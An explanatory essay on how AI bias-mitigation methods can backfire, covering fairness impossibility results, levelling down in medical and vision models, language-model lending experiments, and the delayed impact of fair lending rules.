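# How bias-mitigation measures in AI can themselves produce discriminatory or hazardous outcomes

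## What bias mitigation is and how it can do harm

Bias mitigation is any change to an AI system's data, model, outputs or use that is meant to reduce unfair differences between groups. Banks apply it to credit models, employers to software that ranks job applicants, hospitals to programs that predict illness, and AI companies to chatbots and image generators. Members of each group usually share a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or nationality on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains that US courts distinguish two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding against someone because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected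 group from a policy with neutral wording. Corrections for disparate impact often have to take the protected characteristic into account, which is one reason they are contentious.

A correction for bias can itself cause harm by making results worse for everyone, shifting unfairness onto other people, or making unfairness harder to detect. How often and when this happens is disputed.

### How a lender's model becomes biased

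Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its engineers train a program on records of past borrowers, which include each person's income, debts, length of credit history, postcode, and whether they repaid. The program finds the combination of inputs that best predicted repayment in those records and uses it to score new applicants. The bank approves every applicant whose score is above a threshold.

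A bank's lending model can discriminate without anyone intending it. The bank knows who repaid only among people it approved, so if its loan officers used to turn away sound applicants from one neighbourhood, the model has few of them to learn from. The postcode may act as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic such as race. Deleting race from the records does not solve this. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) judged such "fairness through unawareness" ineffective because the remaining inputs can still predict the missing trait.

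Sparse records also cause harm. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit files for 50 million US consumers to property and demographic data. On a standard measure of how well a score ranks people by risk, a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Neither training a separate model for each group nor reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, narrowed the gap much. About half of the gap came from the contents of the files, such as how few loans or years of history they held. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores for everyone would cut the difference in approval rates by up to half, but that requires better information about people, which adjusting the model can't supply. Applicants who are refused loans also end up with sparser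 files, which makes the problem worse.

### Where people intervene

Engineers can try to reduce bias before, during or after training. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) sorts methods for yes-or-no decisions this way. Before training, a bank can delete inputs, alter recorded outcomes, or give some past borrowers more weight than others. During training, it can add a penalty for group differences to the quantity that the program minimises. After training, it can keep the scores and change the cut-off, for instance by setting a different one for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed that this last method needs no retraining, only the score, the group and a record of outcomes.

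Waller and colleagues note that measured performance often drops after a bias correction. They also warn that the 33 methods they surveyed are not directly comparable, because the inventors tested them with different fairness measures, models and datasets. The two most popular datasets, US census records from 1994 and the files of 1,000 German credit applicants, provide limited evidence for setting a bank's policy.

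Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text, offer more places to intervene. Developers can filter the training text or rebalance it by adding altered copies, for example with the sexes swapped, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes. They can also add a fairness term to the model's original training objective, which helps to preserve what the model has already learned, according to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023). After this initial training, developers can discourage biased answers through alignment training, which shapes how the model behaves, often using human ratings. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) adds methods that act while the model produces its answer, and others that correct the answer afterwards, which suit outsiders who cannot see the model's workings.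 The easiest method is to instruct the model directly, as when a bank tells a chatbot that assesses loans not to discriminate.

### What the bank can measure

Whether a correction has worked depends on what the bank measures. For example, a bank might have two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 500 people who would repay in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

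| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, bank approves | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, bank refuses | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, bank approves | 100 | 160 |
| Would default, bank refuses | 400 | 640 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning for the bank | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group who would repay | 50% | 20% |
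| Selection rate | Share of the group who get a loan | 50% | 32% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of would-be repayers who get a loan | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of would-be defaulters who get a loan | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | Share of loans that go to defaulters | 20% | 50% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and the model fails it. Group B's impact ratio (its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) is 0.64. Under the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Equal opportunity requires equal recall, and the model passes because someone who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same probability in every group. If approval counts as the score, the model fails, because approved applicants have an 80% chance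 of repaying in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and a perfect predictor would violate it whenever base rates differ between the groups.

People want a "positive" decision in lending but fear one in fraud detection or criminal justice, where a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

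### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The gap between 80% and 50% follows from arithmetic:

*odds of repayment among the approved = odds of repayment in the group × (recall ÷ false positive rate)*

The model multiplies the odds by four in both groups. Group A starts at 1 to 1 and ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. Group B starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 1 to 1, or 50%.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) presented an equivalent equation during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The program's maker replied that the label meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when groups reoffend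 at different rates, a label that means the same chance of reoffending for each group must have different error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result for scores: three conditions can hold together only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups' base rates are equal. The conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score across groups for people who truly have the property, and the same average score across groups for people who do not. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. In the bank example, let *y* be the average score of people who would repay and *x* that of people who would not, the same in both groups. Then group A requires 0.5*y* + 0.5*x* = 0.5, and group B requires 0.2*y* + 0.8*x* = 0.2. The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* =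 0, which means the model never errs. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier work shows that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict, except in special cases.

The bank could still have equal recall and equal repayment among the approved if the false positive rate in group B fell from 20% to 5%. It would then approve 160 people from that group who repay and 40 who do not. This would require a much more accurate model for group B and would lower the group's selection rate to 20%.

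Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, in which nearly meeting all the fairness conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that a large set of models can satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria if practitioners accept small differences. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one criterion over another. It also gives no reason to prefer software over people, because it applies to loan officers as much as to models.

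It also takes base rates as fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) instead model people as responding to incentives. Their scheme first equalises error rates, then adjusts rewards or penalties until the groups behave alike, which removes the conflict. The drawback is that the same decision may carry different consequences in different groups. For example, a bank might have to offer them different terms for the same approval.

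*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives what may be the most useful result for mitigation. It covers yes-or-no outcomes and scores that are accurate for the population as a whole. The miscalibration between groups and the differences in score between people with the same outcome, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed budget for a given model. This budget equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people with a yes outcome and its share of those with a no outcome. For the bank, the error is 0.15. Group A makes up 71% of would-be repayers and 38% of would-be defaulters, a difference of 0.33, so the budget is about 0.05. Since error rates are equal, all of it is miscalibration. If an engineer removes the miscalibration without improving accuracy, the same 0.05 becomes unequal error rates.

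A bias correction that reduces accuracy increases total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin ran standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to raise the total. Opposite errors can cancel out in this total, so it doesn't count the people harmed, and it also misses unfairness that comes from bad records. Still, it undercuts the common idea that fairness always requires giving up accuracy, because better prediction reduces the total for yes-or-no outcomes.

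### Harm that a measure causes, moves or hides

A measure causes harm when it produces an error or disadvantage that the uncorrected system did not have. The bank could reach demographic parity by refusing 180 more people in group A and approving nobody new in group B, which is called levelling down. In 2024, Google's Gemini made a different kind of error when it drew Nazi German soldiers as racially diverse. Harm can also be spread across many outputs. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports how many corrections changed a score that combines a language model's competence with its freedom from stereotypes. Corrections for bias about professions lowered the score on professions by 3.16 points on average. Corrections for racial bias lowered it by 1.70 points on race and 3.20 on professions.

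Mitigation can move harm from some people to others. If the bank can fund only 820 loans and splits them equally, 90 people in group A lose a loan and 90 in group B gain one. People will disagree about whether that is just, but it still harms the 90 in group A. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a less visible version, the "debiasing paradox", in which correcting for one trait worsens the position of a subgroup that nobody was counting. For example, correcting for sex alone may disadvantage women without caring duties, or men who have them. Amsterdam's city government saw a shift of this general kind when it corrected a model used for welfare checks.

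Harm can also persist while becoming harder to see. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small language models as mortgage underwriters. They gave the models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications that US lenders had refused. One version used the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large minority population. The other kept the applicant's finances the same but used the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version clearly more often.

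When the researchers then told one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to be fair and comply with lending law, it gave applicants from minority neighbourhoods fewer specific reasons for refusal and more often gave the reason "Other". An applicant refused for "Other" has no specific claim to dispute, such as one about debt. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, the share of refusals citing "Other" rose from 61% without the instruction to 68% with it, while for the white-neighbourhood version of the same applications it fell from 46% to 42%.

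### What to compare a corrected system with

An auditor can tell these harms apart only by comparing the system's results with and without the mitigation measure. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B with no special instruction refused the minority-neighbourhood version 12.0 percentage points more often. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut that gap to 5.6 points, and the remaining gap is harm that the instruction failed to remove. An instruction to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1 points, so it caused the additional 2.1 points of harm.

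The effects may differ in size in the larger models that banks are more likely to use. The prompts also lacked credit scores, and Agarwal and colleagues used a generic prompt format for every model, which may have changed how much effect the instructions had.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares corrected models' answers with those the same models gave when they had no information about race or sex. Instructing the models to avoid bias mostly shrank the differences between groups but moved the answers further from the blind ones. In some cases, a preference for a group became a preference against it. A test that measured only the average gap between groups would have counted much of this as success.

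Models can also be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. In 2023 US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to federal figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Lenders also gave "Other" as the reason for refusal more often to applicants of colour than to comparable white ones. This evidence doesn't show whether loan officers are more or less biased than models, since the refusal rates compare different people and the experiment changed only the neighbourhood. But a bank does not make its treatment of customers neutral by withdrawing a faulty model. Schwartz and colleagues warn against assuming that human control will remove bias, because people's own biases are mostly unconscious.

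### The strong claim and the weak one

The strong version of the case against bias mitigation is that it entrenches discrimination, widens racial and economic divides and erodes trust. *Race After Technology* (Benjamin, 2019) comes close to this position for one class of technology. It includes among discriminatory designs some that aim to fix racial bias but end up doing the opposite.

A version of this argument came from the political right in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025) reported his statement that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". Tech Policy Press' *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* called the reasoning forced and described the order as a means of attacking disparate-impact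 liability more broadly. The bank example supports part of Trump's worry. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a law requiring equal selection rates would make even a perfect model approve people who will default or refuse people who would repay. But a bank can also narrow the gap by getting better information about applicants with thin credit files, which makes its predictions more accurate.

The weak claim is that mitigation sometimes produces discriminatory or hazardous outcomes, under identifiable conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports this claim, noting that current techniques can unintentionally create new biases, although it also cites studies in which mitigation reduced accuracy only slightly. A few well-documented failures are enough to establish the weak claim if we can explain when they occur. The strong claim needs evidence that corrected systems usually leave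 people worse off than both the uncorrected systems and the human decisions they replaced would have.

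## Equality reached by making people worse off

Levelling down is one of the best-understood ways a bias correction can harm people. It can happen because an equality measure requires two groups' rates to match but doesn't specify how high they should be. A hospital can satisfy demographic parity whether it refers every patient for a scan or none, and it can satisfy equal opportunity whether it finds 90% of the cancers in each group or 10%.

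Developers usually set the level at which groups are made equal by choosing the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that this combination of equality and accuracy produces levelling down.

### Why the cheapest correction changes both groups

Most models assign a probability to each person. Suppose a hospital flags every patient whose probability of disease is above 50%, which makes as many decisions correct as possible. If it reverses its decision about a patient at 90%, it goes from being right nine times in ten to one time in ten, an average loss of 0.8 correct decisions. For a patient at 51%, the loss is only 0.02, so reversing decisions about borderline patients reduces accuracy the least.

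Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the hospital flags 20 more people in group A than in group B but has to flag equal numbers. Near the threshold, each group has one patient at every percentage point. The hospital could flag 20 more people in group B, those from 49% down to 30%. The expected loss rises from 0.02 correct decisions for the patient at 49% to 0.40 for the patient at 30%, and adds up to 4.2. Alternatively, the hospital could flag ten more people in group B and stop flagging ten in group A, those between 51% and 60%. Each of these two changes loses 1.1 correct decisions, so the total is only 2.2.

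A program that minimises lost accuracy will choose the second option. On average, between five and six of the ten people dropped from group A are ill.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved a general version of this result. They consider a decision-maker who gains from acting on people who have some property but pays a cost, *c*, for each person acted on:

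*average benefit = average of d × (p − c)*

Here *p* is a person's probability of having the property, and *d* is 1 if the decision-maker acts and 0 otherwise. Without a fairness rule, the best policy is to act on everyone whose *p* is at least *c*. If the policy must also produce equal selection rates or equal false positive rates, the best one sets a separate threshold for each group, in practice more lenient for one and stricter for the other. The proof does not cover equal recall, but Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to it.

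Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the harm using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They assumed that judges would detain the riskiest 30% before trial. With a single risk threshold, judges would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, they would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

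| Rule | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

To equalise detention rates, the rule must detain some lower-risk white defendants and release some higher-risk black defendants. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each additional white detainee means one more black defendant goes free. This is a transfer between groups that also harms victims of crime, whereas in pure levelling down one group loses and the other gains nothing.

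### A screening programme that misses ten more cancers

Suppose a hospital's software screens two groups, each with 100 people who have cancer. It finds 90 of the cancers in group A and 70 in group B. The hospital can raise group B's number to 80 by flagging more of the uncertain cases in that group. Flagging even more would call back more healthy people than the hospital will accept. It can still close the remaining gap by flagging fewer people in group A, so that the software finds only 80 of the cancers there too.

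| | Cancers found, group A | Cancers found, group B | Gap | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Group B raised | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Group A then lowered | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Only the system in the last row satisfies equal opportunity. It misses ten more cancers than the system in the row above, all in group A, and nobody in group B is better off. Some healthy people in group A avoid a follow-up scan, but the hospital had already judged those scans worth doing. The corrected system misses as many cancers as the original, but it would look like a complete success in a report that showed only the gap between the groups.

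Mittelstadt and colleagues, who use a similar lung cancer example, object only to the second change. The first also lowers accuracy, because it calls back more healthy people in group B, but it finds ten more cancers. Software that equalises recall usually makes both changes at once, so the hospital may never see the results of the first change alone.

The judgement changes if the hospital has too few scanners, because flagging fewer people in group A would then free appointments for group B. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for fairness corrections, gives the example of a clinic that can offer follow-up appointments in at most 40% of cases. If the clinic maximises recall for the worst-off group within that limit, recall ends up equal across the groups, because every appointment taken from the better-off group can go to the worst-off one. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates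 losses that scarcity makes unavoidable from losses caused by enforcing equality. A hospital can tell which kind of loss it has by checking whether anyone uses the freed appointments.

### What two popular toolkits do

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether ordinary tools behave this way by running tutorial code from two widely used free toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn's tutorial, which uses US census records, three times, once each to equalise selection rates, recall and true negative rates (the share of people without the property being predicted whom the model correctly leaves unflagged). They also let the model grow more complex than the tutorial does so that it could distinguish between men and women.

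Each time, mitigation raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's. Men's rates fell when the target was selection rates or recall, and women's fell when it was true negative rates. A reweighting example from AI Fairness 360 had the same effect. Some of that toolkit's other examples did not improve fairness even on their training data.

The two tutorials show that a developer who follows standard instructions can cause levelling down without intending to. The developer may not notice, because fairness reports usually give a single number, the difference between the groups, which shrinks whether one group does better or the other does worse. The tutorials can't show how often this happens in deployed systems.

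### Corrections that make every group worse off

Image classifiers can do worse than the hospital in the example. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, comparing men with everyone else. The methods included showing the model more examples from one group, adding a penalty for group differences, and training the model to ignore sex. Every existing method lowered accuracy for the group that already had the lower accuracy. All but one also lowered recall.

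Zietlow and colleagues explain this by splitting each group's error into three parts: noise in the labels (*N*), the model's inability to fit the data (*B*), and errors that come from generalising to new cases (*V*). The unfairness between groups A and B is then:

*unfairness = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|*

A simple model of loan repayment makes many mistakes even on its training data, so *N* and *B* are large, and engineers can balance them during training. But a large image model can fit its training photographs almost perfectly. Both groups' training errors are then close to zero, so a penalty for unequal errors has almost nothing to correct. The remaining gap between the groups is roughly |*V_A* − *V_B*|, which engineers can measure only on photographs kept out of training. The existing methods didn't use such photographs to enforce fairness.

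These methods still narrowed the gap between groups because a worse model can spread its errors more evenly. A model that guesses at random has the same error rate for every group. Anything that degrades the model, such as unsuitable synthetic images or noise introduced during training, can therefore improve its fairness score.

If poor generalisation is the cause, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces by blending similar ones, and added them for whichever group the model classified worst on held-out photographs. With 10,000 training images, accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 85.68% to 85.93%, and overall accuracy also rose slightly. But the difference in recall between the groups grew from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points, so a developer who judged the models by equal opportunity would have rejected the more accurate one. The accuracy gain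 was small, and in the comparison with other methods the synthetic faces also lowered recall, which would matter more than accuracy in cancer screening.

### Results from medical images

Early results in medicine resembled those for faces. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, 2022) compared nine methods and found that those which equalised performance did so by worsening it for all groups. Methods designed to help the worst-off group did no better than balancing the training data. *FAIM* reports a similar problem with emergency-department records, where the "reductions" approach, which Fairlearn's tutorial also uses, improved fairness but performed poorly for every subgroup.

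Newer evidence is more mixed. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model, including on two collections of skin images. It measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant case higher than a randomly chosen benign one. On HAM10000, where the groups were younger and older patients, nine methods lowered AUC for the worse-off group. On Fitz17k, where the groups were people with lighter and darker skin, 12 methods raised it, some only slightly.

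The same method had opposite effects on two datasets. On HAM10000, MCDP, which penalises group differences during training, cut the worse-off group's AUC from 84.7% to 80.3%. The gap between the groups narrowed from 4.1 to 3.1 points because the better-off group's AUC fell even more. On Fitz17k, MCDP raised the worse-off group's AUC from 88.4% to 90.5%, the best result of any method. A hospital therefore has to test a method on its own patients rather than rely on results from elsewhere.

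These results may understate the harm from careless use. Tan and colleagues trained many versions of each method and, where they could, selected one that left neither group worse off on a separate set of images. Developers who select only for a small gap between groups would not screen out versions that make a group worse off.

Other medical studies show that a small gap between groups can be misleading. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), several models that interpret chest X-rays had small gaps mainly because they performed poorly for every group. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) found that six strategies did not differ significantly in how widely performance varied between subgroups, but did differ significantly in performance for the worst-off subgroup. A hospital that looked only at the variation could have picked the strategy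 that performed worst for that subgroup.

A gap between groups can also grow when results improve for both. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a correction to a pneumonia detector that had raised too many false alarms for women. The correction reduced that excess and preserved overall performance. Recall improved for both sexes, but it improved more for men, so the gap in recall grew.

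Some recent methods seem to avoid levelling down. The correction in *FairLLaVA* substantially reduced gaps while keeping overall performance close to that of the best model. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports that a penalty aimed at the worst-off subgroup preserved diagnostic performance. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) reports that fairness penalties of different strengths, applied to software that reconstructs chest X-rays, left image quality stable but barely improved fairness.

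### Can equality justify the loss?

Philosophers were debating levelling down long before anyone applied the idea to software. The levelling-down objection is an argument against strict egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. In their review of the debate, Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a government that ends inequality in public housing by abolishing public housing. A strict egalitarian has to say that this is an improvement in at least one respect. The objection is that it can't be an improvement in any respect, because it is better for nobody.

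The objection depends on the premise that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Strict egalitarians reject that premise. They can say that if fairness matters in itself, a fairer outcome is better in one way even though no one gains from it. Most egalitarians add that equality is one value among several, so they can accept that the last row of the screening table is better in one respect and still reject it because ten missed cancers matter more.

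Rival theories don't support levelling down. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. Lowering group A's recall from 90 to 80 doesn't benefit the worse-off group or bring anyone closer to having enough.

Some researchers defend equal errors on principle. Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, saw no obvious reason why some people should deserve a higher chance of prediction errors than others. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the original gap, but a much weaker reason to create errors for people in group A, who don't deserve them either.

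Equality may also be valuable for its effects. Large inequalities can make some people arrogant and others servile, and so damage a community whose citizens are supposed to be equals. Levelling down can also damage such a community. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them instead, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. Black and white residents lost the same pools, but black residents could see from the closure that the city preferred having no pools to having integrated ones.

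Still, it may sometimes be right for better-off groups to lose an advantage. If a university prefers graduates of schools that admit only men, ending that preference will cause some men to lose their places. A college that spends lavishly on men's sport may be unable to fund women's sport at the same level without cutting the men's budget. In both cases the advantage was unjustified, and the places or the money can go to someone else. Diagnosis is different because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, unless scanners or doctors are scarce.

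People can also level down as a protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry. The county meant the suspension to be temporary, and many gay and lesbian residents understood it as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly degrade a model for the group it serves best, so that nobody would deploy it until it worked acceptably for everyone. That might be defensible as a deliberate and temporary act, but the toolkits level down by default and don't require their users to give a reason.

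### Setting a floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rate constraints. Developers choose a floor, *k*, and look for the most accurate model that meets it in every group:

*maximise accuracy, subject to recall ≥ k in each group*

With a floor of 80%, the hospital in the example would stop at the middle row, with 90 cancers found in group A and 80 in group B. Finding fewer cancers in group A would no longer help the system meet the requirement. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness, Recall, Churn* (2018) had already proposed a "minimum accuracy" for each group and warned that when one group is much harder to classify, a useless model may be the only way to equalise results.

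A floor high enough to produce equality reduces accuracy. In the earlier example, flagging 20 more people in group B led to 4.2 fewer correct decisions, while changing the decisions for ten people in each group led to 2.2 fewer. A lower floor that flags ten more people in group B and leaves group A unchanged would lead to only 1.1 fewer, but group A would still have ten more people flagged than group B.

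Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in the census data. Demographic parity raised the rate of favourable decisions for women and lowered it for men. Setting a minimum rate gave women the same increase without changing men's rate, so men's rate did not have to fall for women's to rise that much. This approach also lost less accuracy than demographic parity did. Raising women's rate to men's original rate lost more accuracy. These results come from the data used to set the thresholds, so the loss of accuracy could differ for new people.

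Zietlow and colleagues point out that recall floors have a weakness too, because a model can reach perfect recall by flagging everybody. The burden of a high floor falls mainly on healthy people who undergo unnecessary tests. How much this matters depends on the test and on how many tests the health service can provide.

Bowel-cancer screening shows the trade-off in practice, although it uses a laboratory test for blood in stool, not AI. The test misses more cancers in women, who tend to have less blood in their samples. Sweden therefore refers women for further investigation at 40 micrograms per gram and men at 80. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) reports that this made detection more equal but led to more colonoscopies that found nothing. The UK used a threshold of 120 for both sexes when the paper was written.

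Abdulrahman and Trengove, who work in the AI division of the drug company GSK, consider the alternative of raising the threshold only for men. That could narrow the gap between the sexes without requiring more colonoscopies than are available, but they reject it because it would miss more cancers in men. They recommend lower thresholds for underdiagnosed groups mainly where follow-up carries little risk and a clinician checks the result first. They expect adjustments for race to be harder to adopt than adjustments for sex, a problem that also affects clinical formulas.

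A floor is also hard to guarantee for a small group, because a model that meets it on a few dozen patients may miss it on the next few dozen. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, calculate how much margin developers need:

*required recall = k + z × √(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n))*

Here *m* is the number of people with the disease in the data used to set the threshold, *n* is the number in the later test, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 60 cases in each dataset, a hospital that wants recall of at least 70% has to aim for about 84%. With 600 in each, 74% is enough. The groups with the least data therefore need the largest margins, which cause the most false alarms.

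To use scarce data better, Rystrøm and colleagues trained 21 classifiers on different portions of it, set a minimum recall for each, and combined their predictions by majority vote. They then averaged the best accuracy achievable at recall minimums between 50% and 100%. On Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin images with only 60 positive cases in its smallest group, the average was 67.7%, compared with 51.3% for an ordinarily trained model held to the same minimums. On HAM10000, it was 71.1% compared with 65.7%. In these comparisons, a fairness requirement went together with better accuracy.

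Rystrøm and colleagues leave the choice of floor to whoever deploys the system. With a floor of 70% for cancer detection, a hospital can still miss three in ten cancers in a group.

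## Loans and other opportunities that harm people later

A bias correction can harm people by taking something useful away, as levelling down does, or by giving them an opportunity that turns out badly. A borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit record than before, and a student who fails a demanding course may leave with debts and no degree. A fairness measure taken at the time of the decision counts both the loan and the admission as successes.

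In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when loans harm borrowers later. They used a deliberately simple model in which a bank makes one round of lending decisions, borrowers repay or default, and their credit scores change accordingly.

### One round of lending

Let *π(x)* be the share of a group with credit score *x*, and *τ(x)* the probability that the bank lends to a member with that score. *Δ(x)* is the average change in score for a borrower who starts at *x*. The group's average score then changes by:

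*Δμ = sum over all scores x of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)*

People whom the bank refuses add nothing to the sum, because the model assumes that their scores stay the same.

In their experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. For a borrower who repays with probability *ρ*, the average change is:

*Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150*

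On average, a borrower with a 75% chance of repaying gains 18.75 points, and one with a 60% chance loses 15. The break-even chance of repaying is two thirds.

The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If a default costs ten times as much, the figure is 91%. Liu and colleagues proved that when the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrowers', a bank that cares only about profit will refuse some people who would benefit from a loan, but its lending won't lower a group's average score. This condition is plausible for an ordinary bank, which loses the sum it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only the interest if the loan is repaid. It is less plausible for a lender that earns money from late fees or sells its loans.

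### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues say a lending policy causes improvement if a group's average score rises, stagnation if it stays the same, and active harm if it falls. The policy causes relative harm if the group's average score ends up lower than it would have under profit-only lending, even if the score still rises. Relative harm is therefore the better test of a bias correction.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members. Ten have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, and there are ten each at 75%, 60%, 50% and 40%. The other 50 have lower chances. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and it lends to the safest people first.

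| Lowest chance of repaying that the bank accepts | Selection rate | Average change in the group's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | +5.25 | Profit-only lending |
| 75% | 20% | +7.13 | Better than profit-only |
| 60% | 30% | +5.63 | Better than profit-only |
| 50% | 40% | +1.88 | Relative harm |
| 40% | 50% | −4.13 | Active harm |

The group's outcome curve plots the average change against the selection rate. It starts at zero, rises while the bank adds borrowers above the two-thirds mark, peaks, and then falls below zero. Liu and colleagues proved that the curve has all or part of this shape whenever people with higher scores gain more from a loan and the bank lends to them first.

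A fairness rule that raises the bank's lending from 10% to 20% of this group helps the group, but raising lending to 50% harms the group. At 30%, the group still does better than under profit-only lending, but the ten people with a 60% chance of repaying lose an average of 15 points each. The group's average can therefore improve even when some people who got loans because of the rule end up worse off.

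### How demographic parity pushes lending too far

Under demographic parity, the bank still chooses the lending rate that both groups share. It makes the most profit by expanding lending until the expected loss on the last borrower in the disadvantaged group cancels out the expected profit on the last borrower in the other group, after allowing for the groups' sizes. For the bank in the example, this means:

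*(A's share of applicants × repayment chance at A's cut-off) + (B's share × repayment chance at B's cut-off) = 80%*

If group A, the disadvantaged group, makes up 18% of applicants and group B's cut-off rises from 80% to 85%, the formula puts group A's cut-off at 57%. Borrowers at that cut-off lose 21 points on average. If the groups were the same size, group A's cut-off would be 75%, and borrowers there would gain on average.

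Demographic parity is riskier for small minorities because a bank that must equalize approval rates would rather accept large losses on a few people than turn away many profitable customers. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that demographic parity does active harm when the minority is small enough, provided that lending to the minority at the rate a bank seeking only profit would choose for the majority would lower the minority's average score.

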